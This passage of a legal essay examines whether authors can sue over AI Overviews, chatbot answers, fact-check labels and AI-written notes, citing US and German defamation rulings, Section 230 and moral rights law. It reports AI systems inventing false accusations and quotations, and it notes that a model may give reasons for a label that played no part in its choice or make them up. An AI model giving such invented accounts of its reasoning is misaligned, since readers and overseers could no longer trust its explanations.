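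Under the decision, a victim could still argue more narrowly that the operator skipped a particular precaution, such as comparing a summary with the pages it cites before showing it to anyone. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery had a language model do this in their study, so it is possible, though doing it for every search would cost much more.

Keane may not be able to rely on carelessness. The judge in Georgia held that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure, someone who has joined a public debate and must meet a stricter standard when suing over statements connected with it. Walters had chosen to comment on gun rights, and he could answer false claims on his radio show. Keane has also joined a debate by writing columns about closing streets, and she can reply in her newspaper. She might therefore have to prove actual malice, the legal name for knowing or reckless falsehood, by clear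 and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than in most civil cases. This makes it harder for authors than for most people to sue over AI errors about the subjects they write on.

### Disagreement, disgrace and lost work

A defamation claim over the summary about the buses would probably fail for lack of harm to Keane's reputation. Many respectable people would close a street without adding buses, and a reader can think her plan is foolish without thinking she is a bad person. Omitting the buses matters to her because they were the point of the column, but defamation law doesn't protect an author's interest in being understood. The summary about disabled people, however, could make readers despise her and editors stop hiring her. It also credits her with a view she never expressed, which may separately be false attribution under moral rights law.

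She would still need to show that the claim harmed her. Some American states presume damage from certain serious accusations, a rule called defamation per se. Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not, but its courts accept emotional distress as an injury. Adams found that Starbuck's fear of an attack on his family was enough for the case to proceed. Walters lost on this element too.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other firms in the solar business. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after finding the claim on Google. That is more tangible evidence of harm than a freelance writer might have, since she may never learn why an editor stopped answering her emails. The two sides spent the first months of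 the case disputing whether it belonged in state or federal court, rather than whether the Overview was defamatory.

Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, found out that a Google AI Overview had wrongly described him as a sex offender. A First Nation in Nova Scotia had read it and cancelled his concert in December 2025. The First Nation later apologized to him. MacIsaac sued Google but discontinued the suit, so no judge has ruled on the case, which had unusually clear evidence that the false description harmed him.

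### Writers mistaken for their subjects

Crime writers are at particular risk because their names often appear beside other people's offenses. James Keene (no relation to the invented columnist) pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs. In prison, he helped the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and the authorities later expunged his conviction. He told the story in a memoir, which became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

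In May and June 2025, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" got Overviews saying that he was serving life without parole. According to one, he had murdered three women. The Overviews cited a Wikipedia page that contained neither claim. The software seems to have confused the author with the man he had informed on.

On September 14, 2026, Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Chicago, let Keene's suit proceed over three of the four Overviews in his complaint, but not over the fourth, which called Keene a convicted drug trafficker. That is close to the crime he had admitted. Reason quotes the ruling at length.

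Google said the Overviews carry a notice that AI "may include mistakes". In a January brief, covered in Law360's *Google* (2026), it argued that such disclaimers keep ordinary users from believing that the product conveys facts. But Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed no disclaimer. Durkin couldn't resolve that dispute on a motion to dismiss, so he left the notice out of his analysis.

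Google also argued that readers could have followed the link and found the truth. Durkin thought the link made matters worse, because a citation suggests that the Overview is summarizing verifiable facts and so gives the reader less reason to look further. The research supports him, since links inside Overviews get only a small share of clicks. He distinguished the Walters case on similar grounds, saying that a person who asks a chatbot to produce a document and gets repeated signs that something is wrong is in a different position from one who runs a basic Google search for a fact.

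That distinction could weaken if people learn to distrust Overviews. For now it seems right, given how many people told the BBC they completely trust AI summaries.

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, spent years reporting on trials around Tübingen. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot chatbot described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, including child abuse and swindling widows, and supplied his address. He filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors declined to pursue it because no person had made the statements. Under German civil law, however, a court can order a company to stop interfering with someone's rights without identifying a guilty employee.

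### Google's own words in Munich

Two Munich publishers took that civil route. One has twelve imprints and an online shop, and the other is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", to searches for the shop's name. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices.

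The Overviews also accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions, changing names to avoid being traced, and ignoring letters. They ended with advice for customers. The software had mixed up the publishers with other companies. It cited a law firm's warning about one of those companies as its first source, although the warning didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers asked for an interim injunction, a quick order to stop the claims, rather than damages. On May 28, 2026, Munich's regional court granted most of their request (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order.

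The main dispute was over whose statements these were. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law treats a search engine that only lists links as an indirect participant in any wrong, and it normally has to act only after someone tells it about an obvious violation. Google argued that an Overview is just another way to display what other websites say. The judges disagreed because the Overviews answered a question in their own words, arranged the answer under their own headings, gave advice, and contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. They also reasoned that Google had to answer for the results because it had introduced the software and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

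Germany's highest civil court had ruled that search engines have no general duty to check pages, because people can't use the internet without search engines and because a search engine has no contact with whoever wrote the pages it lists. The Munich court found that neither reason applies to Overviews, because people can still find things through ordinary links without them, and Google can compare an Overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

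The court's strongest argument was that if Google weren't responsible, a company could suffer a serious false accusation and have no one to sue. The linked websites had never made the accusations against the publishers. With an ordinary search result, the victim can at least sue the website.

The court rejected Google's argument about source links, as a court in Chicago would. It compared people who read only an Overview to people who glance at a magazine's front page and never open it. German law holds publishers responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article corrects it. The Overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link. That point is hard for Google to rebut because it promotes the feature as a way to save time.

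The publishers themselves had also warned Google. Their lawyers emailed a complaint on February 2, and Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address. They resubmitted it through Google's online form. Eight days later, another search produced much the same accusations, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The court said one might consider requiring an operator to check an Overview only after a complaint, but it didn't need to decide because Google had received one and still hadn't compared the Overview with its sources. So it is less clear how the judges would treat an unreported error.

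By the time of the hearing, Google's Overviews had changed and warned readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious company. The court still ruled against Google, because it hadn't given a binding promise to stop and the same software could produce the old accusations again. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for an author who was misquoted in a summary that changed overnight.

Some of the accusations, such as the one about dubious practices, counted as opinion, which German law protects more strongly than factual claims. LG München I gave these opinions little weight because an algorithm had produced them, they didn't express anyone's conviction, and they rested on false facts. This reasoning could matter for AI-generated labels and fact-checks, though American law may treat opinions in them quite differently.

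The publishers lost on two points. The first was the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. Google had to prove the more damaging factual claims, but the court found that this one wasn't damaging enough, so the publishers had to show that it was false, which they failed to do. The second was a sentence that accused them of selling subscriptions by dubious means and collecting debts. It appeared in neither Overview, and the judges wouldn't ban it just because readers might draw that conclusion themselves. This limits how much the ruling would help Keane if a summary left out the buses and readers concluded that she didn't care about people without cars.

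The claimants were publishers, but the case concerned how they treated customers, not the content of their books. The court's reasons for treating the Overview as Google's own statement would also apply to an Overview of a column. But Keane would have to show that the false statement violated her own rights, and a mistake about buses is much less serious than an accusation of fraud.

The ruling wasn't final in June, when *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that Google would appeal. Google told The Decoder that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" rather than how Overviews display web content in general (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). That describes the facts fairly, but the court's reasoning about authorship covers any Overview that goes beyond its sources. In Germany, appeals over interim injunctions stop at the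 higher regional court, so this case won't itself reach the Federal Court of Justice.

### How far the German rulings agree

A Hamburg court had reached a similar result in September 2025. Campact, a German campaigning organization funded by donations, objected when Grok wrote on X that Campact received taxpayers' money. The court issued an interim order against xAI, Grok's developer, treating a statement posted from Grok's account as the company's own. Campact didn't have to show that anyone at xAI knew the claim was false. The order is relevant to any author on X whose posts draw replies from Grok.

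Vetrugno sees convergence between the Hamburg and Munich rulings and two others. A Frankfurt court accepted in principle that an operator could be liable for AI answers under competition law, and a higher court in Hamm based a similar duty on the law against unfair competition. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could give lower courts some guidance.

His list leaves out a case that Google won four days after the Munich judgment. On June 1, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's complaint that AI Overviews recommended cheaper "scent twins" of its products. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, points out that these Overviews stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one. The Berlin judges found that users would see the Overviews as a search feature rather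 than as Google advertising perfume.

The two decisions don't directly contradict each other, because the Berlin case was about trademarks. The court had to decide whether Google was using a brand name in its own business communication, and it could answer no without deciding who would be liable for a false accusation. Both courts considered how far the software's output departed from its sources. An author probably has the best case in Germany when an Overview contains a statement that appears in none of the sources it cites, including her own work.

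### What changes after a complaint

In the United States, notifying the operator can make a hopeless case plausible. Before Keane complains, probably nobody at Google knows that an Overview has attributed contempt for disabled people to her. If she sends the company her column and the same Overview stays up, she can argue that someone then knew it was false or chose not to find out. Walters had no such evidence and hadn't shown that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the particular answer in his case would probably be false.

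Starbuck says he warned Google repeatedly. He complained on X in December 2023 about Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, and a Google employee began corresponding with him. She wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His lawyers sent letters to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that Google's spokesperson responded to the suit by saying the claims mostly concerned errors in Bard that the company had addressed in 2023. But according to the complaint, all 22 statements in the suit date from after the lawyers' letters.

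Volokh thinks that continuing to publish after notice might be enough for actual malice. Adams hadn't seen the letters and didn't know which statements they identified, so she held only that they might have described the same accusations and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, who then did nothing. Starbuck will have to prove all of that. Adams also accepted, for now, an allegation based on the chatbot's own "admission" that Google had deliberately built it to damage people like Starbuck. That admission deserves no more trust than the chatbot's figure for misinformed users. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that he brought a similar case against Meta and later dropped it, so that dispute left no ruling on these questions.

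Keene's suit raises the harder question of what a company knows when it has been told about one error and its software makes another. The court treats him as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. He says Google apologized for the 2025 Overviews and called them an unknown error by its AI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes new examples from the amended complaint he filed on October 14, 2026. In June 2026, an Overview again stated that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September.

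Keene's best evidence is that the false claim about a life sentence reappeared after Google had already heard that he wasn't in prison. He also says he never sold guns, but an apology for calling him a murderer doesn't show that anyone at Google knew this. He argues that Google showed reckless disregard for the truth by failing to fix the problem for seventeen months. Google could answer that it tried, and an honest but failed attempt is some evidence against recklessness. Google hadn't responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it, and no court has accepted either side's account.

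An operator could avoid repeating a false claim by refusing to generate anything about the person who complains. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to produce certain names, including Jonathan Turley's. Turley is a law professor whom ChatGPT had once falsely accused of sexual harassment. If an operator did this for Keane, readers who ask about street closures would stop seeing the false claim about her, but they might also stop seeing that she had written about the subject.

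### Section 230 and generated text

In the United States, even an author who can prove every element of defamation may face an immunity defense, because Section 230 protects online services that carry other people's content. If a reader posts a lie about Keane below her column, she can sue the reader but generally not the newspaper. Google's immunity for a false statement in an AI Overview would depend on whether the statement comes from Google or from the websites the Overview drew on.

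The argument against Section 230 immunity starts with the statute's definition of a content provider. The definition covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, and a company whose model composes a sentence seems to be at least partly responsible for it. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion of the Starbuck case, Volokh and his co-host take this view and argue that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. The law's two main drafters, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have said that they didn't mean it to cover generative AI, and although their recollection doesn't bind a court, the text supports it.

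Operators can point to older decisions about automated tools. In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), cited in Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), a federal judge held that Google kept its immunity when it offered advertisers a tool that suggested keywords, because they were free to ignore the suggestions. *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) is closer to an author's situation. Colin O'Kroley searched Google for his name and found an extract that placed the words "indecency with a child" just before it. The words belonged to a different case on the same page, and Google's software had cut the text in between. A federal appeals court ruled that Google was immune because it had only shortened and displayed someone else's material.

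On this view, an Overview is a more elaborate extract, because a model automatically condenses information from other people's pages to answer a user's question. There is also a practical argument for immunity. If every mistake about a living person could lead to a lawsuit, operators might stop answering questions about people altogether, and readers would lose many accurate answers along with the false ones.

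AI summaries are only partly comparable to extracts. Every word in O'Kroley's search result came from the page, however misleadingly Google cut it, whereas the claim that Keene had murdered three women came from no page that Google cited. Courts often ask whether a company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Under that test, Google would have a decent defense if a blogger invented the remark about disabled people and the Overview accurately reported it as the blogger's claim, but a very weak one if the software made up the remark.

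No ruling in the Starbuck case settles this. Google asked Adams to dismiss the suit over damages, publication and actual malice, and didn't rely on Section 230. It also assumed for that motion that AI output can be defamatory, so it may still contest that later. If courts do hold a company liable only for false statements its software added, Keane could sue Google over those, but only the blogger over any that Google repeated from the blog.

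## Can an author sue over a label or a fact-check?

An American author who sues over a label will probably lose if the label expresses a judgment about her work and readers can find the reasons for that judgment. German law offers other routes. A magazine won against a fact-checker under unfair-competition law, and a Facebook user forced the company to remove a "misinformation" label because his contract didn't provide for one. People chose the labels in all these cases, so applying the rulings to a language model's labels involves some guesswork.

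### From "Center Left" to "partly false"

American law allows suits over false statements of fact but not over opinions. Calling a statement an opinion doesn't always protect it. "In my opinion, Ruth Keane takes money from the bus company" still implies a fact, and she could sue if it were false. German law draws a similar line. According to *Äußerungsrecht* (2025), lecture notes from the Universität Greifswald, a statement is an opinion if a court couldn't use evidence to check whether it is correct.

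"Center Left" is an opinion on either test, because no evidence could settle where the center is. FragDenStaat (2025), a German freedom-of-information group, notes in a legal guide that courts have treated even "racist" as an opinion, and that they usually treat "Nazi" as one too, unless it means that someone belonged to Hitler's party. By the same logic, labeling Keane a party member would be a statement of fact, which would be easier to challenge in court than "Center Left" because it can be checked.

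The label "missing context" is mostly opinion, because every column leaves something out and people disagree about what readers need to know. But the reason given for the label can be factually wrong. If a fact-checker wrote "Missing context: Keane ignores the bus service", the sentence in her column about adding buses would show that the claim is false.

"Partly false" comes closest to a factual claim. If it refers to Keane's figure of 9,000 cars a day, the fact-checker can be proved right or wrong by the city's count. If it means that a true sentence gives a false impression, it is harder to say whether the fact-checker is right. OLG (2026), an order from a German higher regional court, gives the German rule for statements that mix fact and judgment. The law protects the whole statement as opinion if judgment dominates it, especially where separating the two would distort the meaning. Courts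 may still consider whether the factual part is true, unless it has too little substance to matter. A German fact-checker who got the traffic count wrong would therefore have trouble defending the label as a mere rating.

### Stossel's forest fires

John Stossel, an American journalist with more than a million Facebook followers, posted a video in September 2020 about that year's California forest fires. He said the climate had made things worse but bad policies were the biggest cause. Facebook soon put a "Missing Context" label over the video. Viewers who clicked "See Why" and then "Fact Check" reached an article on the website Climate Feedback, which rated this claim as misleading: "Forest fires are caused by poor management. Not by climate change." Stossel objected that he had never made that claim.

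In April 2021, Facebook put the label "Partly False Information" on another of Stossel's videos, a panel discussion about climate change. The linked article criticized several of the panelists' statements, including one that hurricanes weren't getting worse. Stossel said his advertising revenue then fell from about $10,000 a month to about $5,500.

John Stossel sued Meta and Science Feedback, the French nonprofit that runs Climate Feedback, for defamation. In *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2022), Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit and refused to let him amend it.

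DeMarchi first pointed out that the fact-check attributed the claim about forest fires to the video, not to Stossel. She thought this alone defeated his complaint about that label, but it is her least convincing reason, because he had narrated, produced and posted the video. Her next reason applies even if criticism of the video reflects on him. She held that a reviewer could reasonably interpret the video as blaming policy instead of climate, and that this interpretation was an opinion. She cited the ruling against Dan Moldea, who sued over a review of his football book.

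The fact-check dropped a qualifier, since saying that climate wasn't the main cause differs from saying it wasn't a cause. But Stossel had also said that the biggest cause was bad policies, "not the slightly warmer climate", so the reviewer's reading had some support. Keane would have a better argument against a fact-check that said she wanted to close Market Street without adding buses, because her column rules that out. She would still have to show that the mistake damaged her reputation.

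The judge's strongest reason was that the linked articles explained the labels, and Stossel hadn't identified a false statement in either one. Under American law, an opinion based on fully disclosed facts can lead to liability only if those facts are false and demeaning. *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations* (2022), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, calls the case another example of how links to sources can turn a text into opinion that nobody can successfully sue over.

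A federal judge in Chicago, by contrast, thought a link made Google's false Overviews of James Keene worse. The two rulings are compatible because Google's link led to a page that didn't contain the accusation, while Climate Feedback's articles gave the reasons for the labels. But a viewer had to click twice to read those reasons. Someone who saw only "Partly False" knew that fact-checkers had found a mistake but not what it was.

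DeMarchi also wrote that a fact-check is an assessment and not itself a statement of objective fact. That seems too broad, because a fact-checker who misreports a city's traffic count has made a factual mistake. Stossel, however, didn't say which sentence in the fact-check was wrong. He only insisted that his panel video contained no false facts. Another author would have a stronger case if they identified one false sentence in the fact-check and produced a document that disproves it.

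The court didn't decide whether Section 230 protected Meta or whether Meta was responsible for labels that Science Feedback had selected.

### A warning beside every link

NewsGuard rates news sites and shows its ratings beside links in search results and on social media for people who install its browser extension. An article therefore appears with a judgment on the whole site. Consortium News, an independent American news site, complained that NewsGuard's warning accompanied everything it had published, although NewsGuard had criticized only a handful of articles. The site sued NewsGuard for defamation, and sued both NewsGuard and the US government under the First Amendment, alleging that they had worked together.

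Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed Consortium News's suit against NewsGuard and the US government in March 2025. The First Amendment claim failed because the amendment restricts the government, not private companies. Bloomberg Law's *US, NewsGuard Avoid Consortium News’ Trustworthiness Rating Suit* (2025) reports that the site hadn't alleged anything that would make NewsGuard's rating a government act. The defamation claim also failed. Lauria (2025), in *Consortium News’ Suit Against NewsGuard & the USG*, writes that the judge found his site hadn't established that NewsGuard made false statements about it. Consortium News then paid $65,000 toward NewsGuard's legal fees.

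A columnist suing over a rating of her newspaper would have an even weaker case, because the rating isn't about her in particular. DeMarchi dismissed Stossel's suit partly under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts reject weak claims over speech on public issues early and lets winning defendants ask for their legal fees, so the columnist might also face a large bill if she lost. The law protects critics from people who sue to silence them, but the risk of paying those fees may also deter a freelancer with a reasonable complaint from suing.

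### The magazine and the open letter

Tichys Einblick, a German magazine that calls itself liberal-conservative, got a better result. In September 2019, it published "500 scientists declare: 'There is no climate emergency'", an article about an open letter to the UN Secretary-General. Two weeks later, Correctiv, a nonprofit newsroom that checked facts for Facebook, rated the article "partly false". Facebook showed the rating whenever someone opened or shared the article there. In the linked fact-check, Correctiv denied that 500 scientists had signed the letter and disputed some of the letter's claims.

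The magazine asked for an injunction against Correctiv under unfair-competition law. A court in Mannheim refused, largely because it saw Correctiv as a nonprofit news organization informing the public rather than pursuing business interests.

Peukert (2020), a law professor in Frankfurt, argued in *Faktenchecks auf Facebook aus lauterkeitsrechtlicher Sicht* that the Mannheim judges had mistaken the case for an ordinary dispute between two publications, which competition law normally leaves alone. Facebook paid the fact-checkers, and its software cut the reach of posts they rated false or partly false, by more than 80% according to the company. Peukert compared Correctiv to a paid reviewer on an online marketplace. He thought Facebook and the magazine were competitors because both were trying to attract people who wanted news.

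Karlsruhe's higher regional court overturned the Mannheim decision on May 27, 2020. It held that the label unfairly disparaged a competitor, because the average Facebook user would think Correctiv had found mistakes in the magazine's reporting, when nearly all the criticism was about the letter. The court didn't rule against fact-checks on Facebook in general, so Correctiv remained free to criticize the letter.

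In a defamation case, the court would have focused on whether "partly false" was a fact or an opinion. Under competition law, the magazine could win because the display misled readers about what Correctiv had checked. Stossel had a similar complaint, since his fire video explored another writer's hypothesis and the fact-checkers attributed a blunter version of it to him. But DeMarchi read the linked article to work out what the label meant, while the Karlsruhe judges concentrated on the impression the display gave Facebook users. The German approach seems more realistic about how people read labels, but it is also harder on a careful fact-checker, who may have only two words to identify the claim being checked.

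Competition law is of limited use to individual authors, because the person suing normally has to be a competitor. Keane's newspaper might qualify, but a columnist on its staff probably wouldn't. German courts also don't apply it to every public argument. A Frankfurt appeal court said so in July 2025, according to the law firm Härting, in a dispute between the influencers Pia Scholz, known as Shurjoka, and Tobias Huch. The judges prohibited some of Huch's factual claims about Scholz but let him call her a "Hatefluencerin".

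### The label that wasn't in the contract

An ordinary Facebook user won on a simpler claim, breach of contract. In September 2020, he shared someone else's post about Covid, and three days later Facebook labeled it "misinformation", with a link to a fact-check by the news agency dpa. *Zulässigkeit und Folgen der Kennzeichnung von Nutzerbeiträgen als Fehlinformation auf sozialen Plattformen* (2024), a decision by Munich's higher regional court (OLG München), ordered Facebook to remove the label without deciding whether the post was true. Facebook's terms of service let the company delete posts and restrict accounts but didn't mention labels, so labeling the post breached the contract.

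Facebook argued that a label was much milder than deletion, that users could click it away, and that nobody who posts on a social network has a right to be free from comments. The judges replied that Facebook wasn't just another user joining a discussion. Its correction came "von oben herab", or from above, and could embarrass someone in front of many people, even over an honest mistake.

Facebook also argued that the label was dpa's statement. But the notice was a gray box half the size of the post, with buttons, and an average user would know that a news agency couldn't have put it there. OLG München therefore treated the label as Facebook's own statement. DeMarchi did not have to resolve the same question in Stossel's case.

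This reasoning could help authors against any platform that attaches notes to posts, whether people or software write them. It doesn't depend on whether a label states a fact or an opinion, so it might even work against "Center Left". However, a platform can probably avoid such claims by clearly reserving the power to add labels in its terms. The judges said that a linked page of explanations wasn't enough, and did not decide whether users must also get a hearing. The ruling wouldn't help Keane challenge an AI Overview of her column unless she has a contract with Google that covers it.

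### When a model forms the judgment

DeMarchi described the "Missing Context" label as a reviewer's subjective interpretation. The Los Angeles Times labeled Matt Lewis's column center-left, but no one there had read it and reached that conclusion. Opinions usually belong to people, so an author could argue that a label that no person decided on isn't an opinion and deserves no protection.

That argument looks weak in the United States, where courts mainly ask whether a statement can be proved true or false. "Center Left" is just as hard to disprove when a model chooses it. The newspaper could also argue that the label reflects its editorial choices, because it picked the software and the five-point scale. The argument may be stronger in Germany, where the Munich ruling on Google's Overviews gave less weight to opinions that no person held. But those opinions were also based on false facts,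 so the ruling may not help an author whose label comes with accurate reasons.

Disclosing the reasons is also harder for a model. Readers can judge the label for themselves if an operator shows it beside Keane's column, but not if it appears in a feed without the column. An operator could have the model generate an explanation, much as Climate Feedback wrote an article. But a model may give reasons that played no part in its choice of label, or make them up. Suppose it calls her column "misleading" because she "claims to have counted the cars herself". That reason is a false statement of fact, even though the word "misleading" might be a safe opinion.

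American operators therefore have a legal incentive to give reasons and to check them. Checking matters more, because an invented reason could let Keane use her column to disprove a label that nobody could otherwise disprove.

### Who wrote a crowd-rated note?

Responsibility for a false Community Note on X may depend on who drafted it. If a volunteer writes that Keane invented her traffic figures, Section 230 probably protects X, because someone else wrote the words. X's algorithm determines whether the public sees the note, but American courts have generally let services choose which of their users' posts to display. X should have much the same protection when an outside developer's AI note writer proposes the note. Keane could still try to sue the volunteer or the developer.

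SpaceXAI has a weaker claim to immunity for notes by its own Community Writer, because it runs both the platform and the model that writes them. Volunteers rate these notes but don't write them. A newspaper that let readers vote on which of its articles to print would still be the author of those articles.

The ratings may help SpaceXAI more on the question of fault. It could argue that publishing a note wasn't reckless when raters who usually disagree had found it helpful. Keane could answer that they were judging helpfulness rather than truth. She should also send her evidence to the company directly, because an appeal to X's raters might not show that anyone at the company knew the note was false.

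Under the reasoning in the Munich contract case, a German court might treat any note on X as the company's own statement, because only X can attach it to a post. X has long presented its notes as context that readers added, which is a fair defense when a volunteer wrote the note but not when Grok drafted it.

Responsibility is harder to assign for Collaborative Notes, which Grok and contributors write together. If the accusation against Keane was in Grok's first draft, the company can't easily blame a user for it. If a contributor suggested it and Grok rewrote it, the contributor and the company may both be responsible. Keane would need the note's revision history to find out whether Grok or a contributor introduced the accusation.

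## Do moral rights and copyright protect authors from AI summaries?

Moral rights let an author object to changes in her work, but most AI summaries don't change the work, so these rights seldom help. They are more useful when an AI system invents a passage and attributes it to her. Copyright can stop a summary that reuses too much of an author's wording or retells her novel, but it doesn't stop anyone from reporting what she argued. In Europe, she can also demand that false personal data about her be corrected, which may help with some mistakes that the other laws don't cover.

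### The test in the Berne Convention

Article 6bis of the Berne Convention lets an author claim authorship of her work. It also gives her the integrity right, which lets her object to any "distortion, mutilation or other modification" of the work that would harm her honor or reputation. In 1948, the member countries extended the integrity right to other derogatory acts in relation to a work ("toute autre atteinte à la même œuvre" in the current French text, *Convention de Berne pour la protection des œuvres littéraires et artistiques*).

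An author therefore has to show that someone did something to her work and that it harms her honor or reputation. A bad annotation can easily fail the first part. The label "Center Left" beside Ruth Keane's column, a note about her traffic figure, and a rebuttal at the foot of the page all leave the column unchanged. She would have to argue that they are derogatory acts in relation to the work, which would open every hostile review to the same claim.

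A summary is harder to classify. If software shortens Keane's column by deleting sentences, including the one about buses, it mutilates her text. If it writes "Keane wants Market Street closed to cars at weekends", it has written a new sentence about her text. Most AI summaries paraphrase, so operators can say they described the work without modifying it. The podcast that Academia.edu made from Bonnie Shucha's article is closer to a modified work, because it retold the article at length and added an example that wasn't hers.

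An invented quotation doesn't alter the column either, but it presents someone else's words as Keane's. Article 6bis doesn't expressly cover false attribution, so she would have to rely on national law.

### How four countries apply the test

British law defines the integrity right narrowly. Under section 80 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an author can object only to a "treatment" of her work, meaning an addition, deletion, alteration or adaptation, which rules out labels and rebuttals. The treatment must also distort or mutilate the work, or otherwise harm the author's honor or reputation. Judges have disagreed about whether distortion is enough by itself. In *Confetti Records v Warner Music* (2003), a dispute over a rap added to a dance track, the judge held that distortion alone is not enough and found no evidence that the rap had harmed the composer's reputation.

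The British right also has exceptions that affect journalists. It doesn't cover works made to report current events, or work written for a newspaper or magazine and published there. Keane couldn't use section 80 if her own paper cut the paragraph about buses. The newspaper exception covers later uses elsewhere only if they leave the published version unmodified, so it doesn't seem to protect a search engine that publishes a shortened version of her column. But she would still have to persuade a court that an opinion column isn't a report of current events.

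Employees have less protection. An employer that owns the copyright can change a staff member's work, or let others change it, unless her name appears or has appeared on it. A staff researcher with a byline keeps the right, but her employer can avoid liability by stating prominently that she didn't consent to the changes. A heading such as "AI-generated, not approved by the author" might be enough.

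A Canadian moral rights case shows how much can depend on proving harm to an artist's reputation. Michael Snow made a sculpture of 60 flying geese for the Eaton Centre, a shopping mall in Toronto, and in 1981 the mall tied red Christmas ribbons around their necks. Snow won because the judge held that an artist's own opinion about harm to his reputation counts if he reaches it reasonably, and other art experts supported him. The ribbons are a fair analogy for annotation because the mall could remove them without marking the sculpture.

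In 1995, a court awarded the novelist Doric Germain nothing for moral rights after a school anthology printed long extracts from his book *La vengeance de l'orignal*, leaving out subplots and context and putting passages in the wrong order. The court in *Prise de parole v. Guérin* accepted that the anthology's publisher had substantially modified the novel without Germain's knowledge, and that this had shocked and distressed him. But it also required objective evidence of harm. Neither his colleagues nor the newspapers had mocked him, and he hadn't heard any complaints. The court did award Germain's own publisher $10,000 because of the defendant's conduct.

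That is discouraging for authors, since AI summaries often leave out context in the same way. A reader who thinks less of Keane because of a summary has no reason to complain to her, because he believes the summary is accurate. Madison Williams-Hoffman would have had better evidence against Elsevier's Q&A, because other scientists could have told a court what they think of a study based on three samples.

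Canadian authors can also object if someone uses their work in association with a product, service, cause or institution in a way that harms their honor or reputation. They can do so even if the work hasn't been changed, so this right might apply to a chatbot attached to a novel. But the novelist would still need the kind of evidence Germain lacked.

In Germany, section 14 of the Copyright Act lets an author prohibit any distortion or other impairment of her work that could endanger her legitimate intellectual or personal interests in it. Courts weigh those interests against the other party's. The context in which a work is used can be enough to violate this right. In 2017, the Federal Court of Justice held that the NPD, a far-right party, had violated the rights of the band Höhner by playing its songs at campaign events, although the party hadn't altered them. A label that wrongly tied Keane's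 column to an extremist movement would raise a similar problem. A rebuttal is different because readers wouldn't think she agreed with it, and critics' freedom of expression weighs heavily against her claim.

French law gives authors the strongest protection. An author has a permanent right to respect for her name, authorship and work. The law doesn't mention honor or reputation, so she usually doesn't have to prove harm to either. Keane might have a good case in a French court against a shortened version of her column that left out its condition about buses. A paraphrase would be harder to challenge, because the court would first have to treat it as a version of her column.

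France's highest court considered an early kind of automated summary in 1987. Microfor, a Canadian company, sold a computerized index of Le Monde's articles with short extracts. The court sided with Microfor, partly because readers of the extracts would still need the articles. That reasoning supports Google less well, since AI Overviews substantially reduce how many people click through to other websites.

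An author may have waived her moral rights before AI summaries of her work become an issue. In Britain and Canada, she can't transfer these rights but can waive them, and a British waiver can cover works she hasn't written yet. A standard contract could therefore remove her right to object to software that didn't exist when she signed. German law lets her consent to particular changes but protects the core of the right. A general advance waiver has little effect in France, whose courts have also protected foreigners. In 1991, they let the heirs of the American director John Huston object to a colorized version of *The Asphalt Jungle*, although the studio owned the film under American law.

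### Words the author never wrote

Section 84 of the British act lets people sue if a publication falsely names them as the author of a literary work. They don't have to prove harm, and the exceptions for newspapers and employees don't apply.

The epidemiologist Norman Noah relied on an older version of this right in *Noah v Shuba* (1991). A magazine article had quoted his guide to hygienic skin piercing and added words to the quotation that he hadn't written. The court held that this was false attribution even though he had written much of the quoted passage. Software that adds an invented sentence to a real quotation does the same thing as the article.

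The imaginary quotation "Cars are strangling this street" is a harder case, because a court might doubt that five words are a literary work. Section 84 also covers false attribution of authorship, not of opinions. If a summary says that Keane thinks closing the street would ruin half the shops, it misrepresents her view but doesn't attribute the sentence to her.

A disclaimer doesn't necessarily protect the operator. In 1998, the politician Alan Clark won a case against the publisher of the Evening Standard, which had printed parodies of his diaries under his name and photograph. The introduction named the real writer, but the judge thought many readers would still believe Clark had written the parodies. A notice that AI can make mistakes is weaker than that introduction, since it doesn't tell readers who wrote the quotation. However, a publisher that merely puts a text online infringes section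 84 only if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the attribution is false. Keane should therefore send the operator her column and a complaint before she sues.

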